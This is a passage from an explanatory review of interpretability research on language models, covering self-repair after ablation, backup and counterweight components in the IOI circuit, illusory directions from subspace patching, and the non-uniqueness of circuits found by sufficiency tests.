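With erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 4 − 4 = 0 in the intact network and 0 + 0 = 0 after x is ablated. With replacement, f is 0 when x is present and 4 when x is missing, so the output is 4 both times. Ablating x doesn't change the output of either network, even though x produced the whole output of the intact replacement network and never had any net influence on the output of the erasure network.

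### Repair without a spare part

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the output doesn't lose:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

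Self-repair occurred for many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no other component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor after it:

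change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and rescaling multiplies what remains by S/S′ = 1.02, then removing the head leaves a logit of 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda observed such repair even for a head in the last layer of a small model, where no later component could compensate. They roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

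Erasure explains another part of the repair. In the paper's example, a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few such neurons often supplied much of the repair in the last MLP block, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In one model, no single neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the words with the most repair.

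In the erasure case, the head's direct effect overstates its importance, and the ablation doesn't underestimate it. The head and the neuron together contributed 0.3x to the output before the ablation, and the model has no second way of producing what the head produced.

The backup name movers look more like real spares, but Rushing and Nanda found that they sometimes move names on ordinary text even when the rest of the model is intact. When given the residual stream from the regular name movers' layer, the backup heads also started copying names. Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation is that many heads respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and the first head to copy it also cancels the signal. Removing that head leaves the signal in place for the next one. This kind of backup wouldn't work for every step of a computation. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token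 and induction heads, which do more basic work, don't seem to show self-repair.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups directly. The researcher names a primary set of components, such as the three main name movers, and then ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already removed:

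score = size of the effect with the primary set removed − size of the effect in the intact model

Effect size depends on the squared changes in the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. In the OR example, with A as the primary set, ablating B changes the logit by 0 when A is present and by 4 when A is absent, so B gets a high score. A component gets a score of 0 if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally in both conditions.

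Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always find a backup. The proof constructs a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. Let b be the activity of a backup and n the activity of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1. Leaving out constants, the output is:

logit = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q is 1, so b is multiplied by 0 and the logit is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or changing it slightly therefore has no effect. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Since b and n also have the same activity, any score that uses only activity, influence on the output and ablation effect must rank them equally. Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the logit equals b. Ablating b now takes the logit from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

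The proof applies only when backups are perfectly dormant and components are measured one at a time. GPT-2 small's backups are not perfectly dormant, and comparing heads can reveal them without ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the strength of each head's output varied with that of the name movers, and this ranking identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

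On their IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowers it only to 2.29. The direct contributions of the heads change far more:

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution with the name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

Gong and colleagues then checked whether their score could pick out the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard method that scores heads in the intact model reached 0.665. Removing a different set of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave an average AUC of 0.40,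 so the high score depends on removing the right heads.

They also tested whether the backups' response preserves the output. They removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight backup heads at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

A circuit can therefore match the intact model and still wrongly predict what happens after damage. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the gap to 0.24. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests, the score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

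The other 133 heads, shown in the last row of the table, went from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16, while the backups gained 1.11. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the known backup group. In the intact model, those heads had, on balance, worked against the right name.

### Counterweights and the dose law

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base a general account of self-repair on this kind of opposition. They argue that the compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition.

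They asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Every statement had a partner with the same wording except for one detail, which made the opposite verdict correct. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it along a scale, λ:

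- At λ = +1, the core has its normal value for the statement.
- At λ = 0, it is halfway between its values for the statement and the partner.
- At λ = −1, it has the value it takes on the partner.

At each dose they measured the contribution, E, of later neurons and other small units, which they call directions. E is the amount by which the preference for the right verdict falls when they replace a direction's activity with its activity on the partner statement at the matching dose. For most directions it roughly followed a straight line:

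E = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ (gamma) is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. In the intact model it contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which works against the right verdict. It contributes −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the model whose core is neutral would see the contribution rise by 0.73 and might well call the neuron a backup.

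Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers fitted the line, all with a negative γ. One of the negative name movers had the γ of largest magnitude, −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

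The scale also helps to explain why self-repair looks so erratic. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that 4 is neutral. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero moves it past the partner's value, to λ = −2. On the false statement, setting it to zero moves it past its own normal value, to λ = +2, which exaggerates its signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is better on average but still uneven. For one of the two name movers in the IOI experiment, it gave a λ outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of the prompts.

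The evidence that the responses follow a straight line rather than another smooth curve is weak. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three doses and then tested them at λ = +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Both test doses lie between fitted ones, and joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the results better. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. The main experiment also covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions for their effect of raising or lowering the logits of words related to truth and falsehood. The split between counterweights and relays may be quite different in other parts of these models.

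### Where the two accounts conflict

Both accounts predict that certain later heads contribute more once the name movers are removed, but they differ on what those heads do before the removal. In one account, the heads are dormant backups that have no effect until the name movers fail, while in the other they are counterweights that already act against the name movers in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues' measurements are evidence against a sudden switch. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and checked, at each level, how much further the logit difference fell when they ablated a backup. The average drop was 0.047 with the name movers at full strength, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090, and 0.104 with the name movers fully off. The increases are nearly equal, as the dose law predicts.

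The same measurements count against standing opposition, at least for these heads. The backups weakly support the right name in the intact model. Ablating one while the name movers were at full strength lowered the logit difference, and the eight backups together contributed +0.57.

A negative γ is compatible with this. A head with an own value of +0.10 and a γ of −0.05 contributes +0.05 in the intact model and +0.10 when the core is neutral. It supports the right name in both cases, yet it qualifies as a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues would describe the +0.05 as support of 0.10 minus a standing opposition of 0.05. The numbers fit equally well with a head that copies the name more strongly when other heads copy it less, which most people would call a backup.

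The two papers also report different results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as an example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it. These results may not contradict each other, since Gong and colleagues removed three name movers, Ahmad and colleagues altered only two, and the two groups measured the head's contribution differently.

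Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tried to measure both kinds of repair. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in IOI prompts. The output recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and rescaling supplied about 0.14. The remaining 0.51, which Gupta and colleagues call the backup response, is the net change in every other head and MLP block. Some of it could come from neurons that had been opposing the name, so we can't tell from this figure how much real backups contribute. But the known suppressing heads account for only about a third of the repair.

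The deliberately chosen strengths in both papers go no higher than normal, so a more decisive experiment would turn the name movers up as well as down. A dormant backup is already off at normal strength, so its contribution should stay near zero when the name movers are turned up further, while a counterweight's contribution should keep falling and become negative. The experiment would need to vary all three name movers together and measure each backup head on individual prompts. Both papers report averages, which can rise smoothly even if a head switches on abruptly at a different point on each prompt.

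### A search that found no backup

Some mechanisms appear to have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models (GPT-2 small and three with 3 to 4 billion parameters) choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for an animate noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for an inanimate one like "storm". The circuit they found in each model, a set of connections between components, had a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

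When Punzo and colleagues disabled only the 20 highest-ranked connections, faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all four models. No other set of 20 they tried lowered it below 0.58. They then removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the network for another one. The best they found had a faithfulness below 0.001. When they removed just the top 20 connections and searched again, the best circuit had a faithfulness of 0.06.

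This is good evidence against a second compact circuit for these sentences. Punzo and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out a backup spread thinly across much of the network, or one that a different search would find.

It also matters where the damage occurs. The connection from the input to the first MLP block, an early step in processing the verb, has one of the highest scores. Cutting it may deprive later components of the information they need, including any that could have served as backups. The IOI circuit shows a similar pattern. Removing the name movers lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.28, but Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads or the induction heads, which work earlier in the circuit, lowers it by about 1.3. The backup name movers can replace the last step only because the earlier steps still supply the information about which name to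 copy.

### What survival and loss show

When a behaviour survives an ablation, the rest of the network can produce it without that component, at least on the tested prompts. The component may still contribute most to the behaviour in the intact model, as the name movers do. Researchers can check this by measuring its direct effect, then repeating the ablation with later components held at their normal outputs. If the answer's logit now falls much further, the later components were compensating for the loss. Ablating these suspected backups in the intact model then helps show whether they took over the missing component's role or merely opposed the answer less after the ablation. If they normally oppose the answer, removing them should raise its logit.

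Removing the mechanism a model normally uses for a task does not guarantee that the model loses the ability. If the damaged model still does the task, it has the ability under that condition. For example, ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small did not stop it from identifying indirect objects.

If a model loses a behaviour after an ablation, the output depended on something the ablation disturbed. The ablated component may have performed a step of the task or supplied a signal that many other components depend on. The loss may also come from a badly chosen replacement value or from general damage, so researchers need the usual controls here too.

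If a model clearly loses an ability after researchers remove a mechanism, that shows only that no backup made up for the damage in the altered model on the inputs they tested. The network might still reach the same answer another way when prompts are worded differently.

Results from a small model also may not hold for a large one. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from Pythia models of different sizes. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. The larger model did have backups, because in a related test with somewhat more damage, its loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from responding. But they made up for much less of the damage than the smaller model's did, so a component that looks dispensable in a small model may be necessary in a larger one.

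## Can an experiment switch on a pathway the model does not normally use?

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the loss. Patching can make a component look more important than it is. Changing a model's internal activity may put the model into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The risk is greatest when a training procedure searches for whichever change has the desired effect.

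### Patching a direction

Wang and colleagues patched whole attention heads in their IOI experiments. But a component's activity usually carries several pieces of information, and many of these seem to correspond to directions in the activity rather than to single neurons. Subspace patching therefore changes the activity along only one or a few directions.

Let h be a component's activity in the run on an original prompt or on a source prompt, and let v be a direction of length 1. The dot product v · h measures how far the activity extends along v. The patch gives the original activity the source's value along v:

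patched activity = h(original) + [v · h(source) − v · h(original)] × v

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds v by training:

1. The researcher writes down a simple procedure that the model might follow. For IOI, one step could be to work out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.
2. The researcher collects pairs of prompts and works out what the procedure would answer on the original prompt if that one variable had its value from the source prompt.
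3. Training adjusts v until patching along it makes the model give those answers. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests v on new pairs. The share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the original prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the source prompt is the same text with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John". The correct answer to both is "Mary". But the signal in the source run amounts to "avoid the first name", and the first name in the original prompt is Mary, so if v carries that signal, the patched model should answer "John".

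The training in step 3 rewards the right output, however the patch brings it about.

### How a patch can create an effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a search can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no path to the output, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value on every natural input.

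Suppose a component's activity is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the output is 2y. Then x is disconnected. If y is 0 on every input, y is dormant. Let the activity be (0, 0) on the original prompt and (2, 0) on the source prompt, so that the two differ by (2, 0). Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2:

v · (2, 0) = √2

edit = √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The patch changes y from 0 to 1 and the output from 0 to 2, although no natural input changes y. The prompts differ only in x, but the patch measures that difference along v and writes it back along v, which puts half of it into y.

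| What the experimenter patches | Edit | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| x only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activity | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | +2 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | −2 |

The edits in the last two rows add up to the edit for the whole activity. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output only because it leaves out the other half of the change, which would cancel the effect.

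MLP blocks have many directions that can be involved when an experiment switches on an unused pathway. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activity have no effect on the block's output.

### The illusory direction in IOI

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. The block takes its input from the residual stream, which carries the signal, so its hidden neurons vary with the signal. But Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributes little to the task.

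They trained one DAS direction in the block's hidden activity and another in the residual stream just after the block. They mainly measured the share of the logit difference that a patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activity | −8% | 123.6% |
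| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that has no path to the output eliminated most of this effect. Nothing in the residual stream is completely disconnected from the output, so the equivalent test there removed the part of the direction that the name movers don't read. This hardly changed the residual-stream direction's effect. The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so the MLP direction had not merely fitted its training examples.

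They also generated random weights for the MLP block, trained a direction in the resulting activity, and added the change it caused to the real block's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the direction trained in the real block. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so a successful direction in such a block is no evidence that the block has learned to do anything with them.

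The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, has good independent support. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. The cosine between the two is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions and 1 for identical ones.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as real discoveries about how a network's representations work. They argue that the next step of the computation generally ignores some of the variation in natural activity, so a test that penalises disconnected parts will also reject good explanations.

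Their main example is a toy network from the original paper that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the hidden activity is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number therefore carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part shrinks the direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this shorter direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

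That 20% depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and at that length the shortened direction produces the full 5. The network's illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also produces the full 5 once its disconnected part is removed, because what remains points the same way as the shortened direction. So the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one here, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider point. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would mix the activity of different components, which seem to do different jobs.

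Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference, though the change is negligible. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.3 before patching, so the patch moved it by roughly 1.5, which is substantial for one component in a circuit where several heads contribute to the output.

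The critics have a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The experimenters trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way might only produce one particular answer.

Much of the dispute is about how to describe results that both groups accept. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they too found that the MLP blocks carry hardly any information about the names' positions. In the two-number example, one can say that y plays no part in the computation, or that the component contains two pathways whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP block between two communicating components. Cancellation occurs in real models, as the negative name movers show, but it would be strange if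 all those blocks contained learned pathways that cancelled exactly. The experiment with random weights suggests that the geometry is enough to produce one. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction reveals how GPT-2 would respond to a state it doesn't normally enter, but this is not evidence of how it does IOI.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that many kinds of patch, not just DAS, produce unnatural states, which they call divergent. For example, suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They also found divergence in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

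Divergence is harmless if it does not affect the later computation. For example, if later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs in that context. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs, and so undermines a claim about the natural mechanism.

Grant and colleagues build a small network that labels an input as A when the sum of three units is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, natural B inputs activate none, and neither activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activity to the activity on a B input changes its label to A. But for one of the two B inputs in the example, the first two units stay inactive and the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third, so the intervention produces the label through a pathway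 that no natural A input uses.

Such an edit can work as intended in one context and change the behaviour in another. In an extended version of the network, the edited input gives labels A and B a score of 0.25 each and a third label, C, a score of c − 0.5, where c depends on the context. Ties go to A. When c is 0.5, C scores 0 and the network answers A, as intended. When c is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network answers C. Without the edit, C's score in that context would have been −0.1. Researchers can't test every context, and one who tested only contexts with a low c would miss the problem.

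Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is used to support. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produces it. To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training that pulls patched states towards natural states with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this worked without lowering accuracy. But a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

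### A benchmark with planted pathways

To test a detector of hidden pathways, researchers need cases where they already know whether one exists. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

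A planted unit measures the model's state along some direction and switches on only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set that threshold just above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays off on those prompts, but a patch that pushes the state further can activate it. Whenever a patch produced the expected answer, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

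On the pronoun task, these false successes tended to lie closer to the model's natural states than the genuine ones did, although one might expect them to lie unusually far away. Perhaps this is because a planted pathway lets a small change to the model's internal state decide the answer.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. They repeat the patched run, but hold each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. Then they calculate:

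hidden-pathway contribution = loss of logit difference under these limits ÷ typical logit difference on natural prompts

If the typical logit difference is 4, and the limits reduce a patched run's logit difference from 5 to 1, the contribution is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The table gives the AUC for separating false successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

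| Test | Planted pathway pushes single units outside their normal range | Every neuron stays within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limits on each later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Limits, after moving later activity towards natural patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column are partly guaranteed, because the limits directly suppress the out-of-range activity these pathways depend on. In the last column, only the combination of neuron values is unusual, and no test detects these pathways reliably.

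The benchmark also shows that DAS readily uses a shortcut. Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways push units outside their normal range. In 81% to 100% of its successes, the planted pathways accounted for more than half of the preference for the answer. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

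False successes of the detectable kind seem to be rare in unmodified models. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful patches had a contribution above 1. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using either the direction it had originally found or the one along which the activity varies most, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B had a contribution above 1. These are only suspected false successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism there, and limiting neurons may itself trigger self-repair.

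The 0.8% figure may also be too low. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught at least 80% of false successes when units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The test covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can also miss a pathway that works through attention.

### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a simpler reference, the effect of copying the whole state from the source run at the same place. This involves no training, so no training objective can inflate the effect. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output back, as in the two-number example, where +2 and −2 add up to 0.

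Tanyel and Ayvaz measure effects as a share of the total effect, which is the change in the output from replacing the entire input. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a movie review and chooses between "great" and "terrible". Copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in a middle layer moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while copying only its component along a DAS direction moved it by 0.86. Nearly all of the difference disappeared when they kept the attention weights from the original run, so the DAS patch had worked mainly by changing how later positions attended to the verb.

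Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total.

Most of the excess comes from the training objective, which in standard DAS keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the source answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, the learned effect came close to that target. They therefore recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect, along with how much of the learned effect remains when attention is held fixed.

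These results are consistent with Liu and Chen's low figure. Liu and Chen counted a patch only if out-of-range neurons contributed more than a typical natural logit difference to its effect, which excludes small effects. They also did not limit attention, and holding attention fixed removed three quarters of the summed DAS effect at Tanyel and Ayvaz's 4,300 places.

Their comparison checks the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. For IOI, copying only the well-supported residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than copying the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), so a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. Copying a whole state isn't perfectly natural either, because the rest of the run still comes from the original prompt. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at two words of a review moved the answer by about 120% of the total effect.

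### What a successful patch establishes

A patch that produces the expected answer shows that the rest of the network can turn the patched state into that answer. Showing that the model normally uses this state also requires evidence from unpatched runs. The direction should vary on natural inputs, the components that supposedly write and read it should actually write and read it, and removing it should damage the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states. If copying the whole state has no effect, that counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, since another component may hold the same information or compensate for the change, as a backup head does.

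An experiment also fails to show an ability if it supplies the answer, and a patch from another run can easily do this. If a patch from a prompt about the Colosseum makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" comes from the Colosseum run. The experiment would show that the model can locate landmarks only if the model itself worked out the answer from the question, and also succeeded on landmarks that were not used to find the patch.

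The experimenter should also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, what looked like the model's ability may have come from training the patch. If the model passes these checks but still needs the patch to answer, it has the ability only under that intervention. The evidence would be stronger if the direction, read without patching, also predicted which new questions the model answers correctly.

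## If a circuit is enough to perform a task, is it the model's way of performing it?

Researchers now often find circuits automatically, by searching for a small part of the model that passes a sufficiency test. Like training a patch, this search selects for the right output, and there may be several ways to produce that output.

### What a sufficiency test measures

Most of these procedures choose connections rather than whole components. A connection, or edge, carries what one component adds to the residual stream into a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit in this sense is a list of the ones to keep.

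Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, illustrate the test with grammar. The experimenter runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". Every connection outside the circuit instead carries the value it has on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Nearly all of the model is outside the circuit, so it will answer "is" unless the circuit carries everything that matters. The score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and this version of faithfulness takes the altered prompt as its zero point:

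faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered prompt) ÷ (full model's score − score on the altered prompt)

If the full model scores 0.8, the altered prompt gives −0.7 and the circuit scores 0.5, faithfulness is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A value above 1 means the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

A high score shows that the circuit's connections can produce the answer. But the test compares the circuit only with the full model, so a very different circuit could score just as well.

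### Two subnetworks with the same answers

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would allow only one value for it. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

A circuit can be enough to perform a task without being the model's way of performing it. For example, a small network might compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its four hidden units detect "at least one", "both", "only the first" and "only the second". The network adds the first, third and fourth units, subtracts the "both" unit, and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5.

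| Inputs | "At least one" − "both" | "Only the first" + "only the second" | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer on every input when the other pair is set to zero. The pairs share no units and follow different procedures. Both are active all the time, so neither is a backup for the other. Choosing the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't decide between them, because both have two units. Of the 15 ways to keep at least one hidden unit, six give the right answer on every input.

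A necessity test doesn't answer the question either. Removing the "both" unit makes the network wrongly output yes for (1, 1), because nothing cancels the "at least one" unit. The "both" unit is therefore necessary in the full network, even though the second pair computes the function without it.

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions like this one so that they could check every candidate explanation. In one network trained on exclusive or, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network's activity, as researchers do with DAS, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places. Larger networks had more explanations. These were toy networks, though, and a language model might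 still have only one way of doing each task.

### Searching for circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They count a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is within a small tolerance, ε, of the full model's:

accuracy of the circuit ≥ accuracy of the full model − ε

Circuits for a task are non-unique if two different ones are both faithful. This alone is a low bar, because adding one useless connection to a faithful circuit produces another. Strong non-uniqueness also requires a small overlap:

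overlap = number of connections in both circuits ÷ number of connections in either

Chen and colleagues search for a circuit by training an on/off switch for each connection while the model's weights stay fixed. Training rewards a circuit for answering correctly, using few connections, and leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task without it. Connections that are off carry zero, so the circuit has to work by itself. They call such a circuit a sheaf. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

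For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both of which ranked the right name higher on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. For eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlaps were between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Backup components, which can give a model more than one circuit for a task, don't explain this result well. When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either some of the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit, as the "at least one" unit did in the network above.

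Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions. Different contributions can have the same sum, as 3 and 1 do with 2 and 2. With thousands of connections, there can be far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, so some circuits with little in common must have almost the same effect. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences between these sums won't change the model's output. This argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other. They could both be wrong, but Chen and colleagues assume separately that both stay close to the full model. The assumption of fixed contributions is also a strong one, because self-repair can change how much a connection contributes.

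### Three connections that nearly solve IOI

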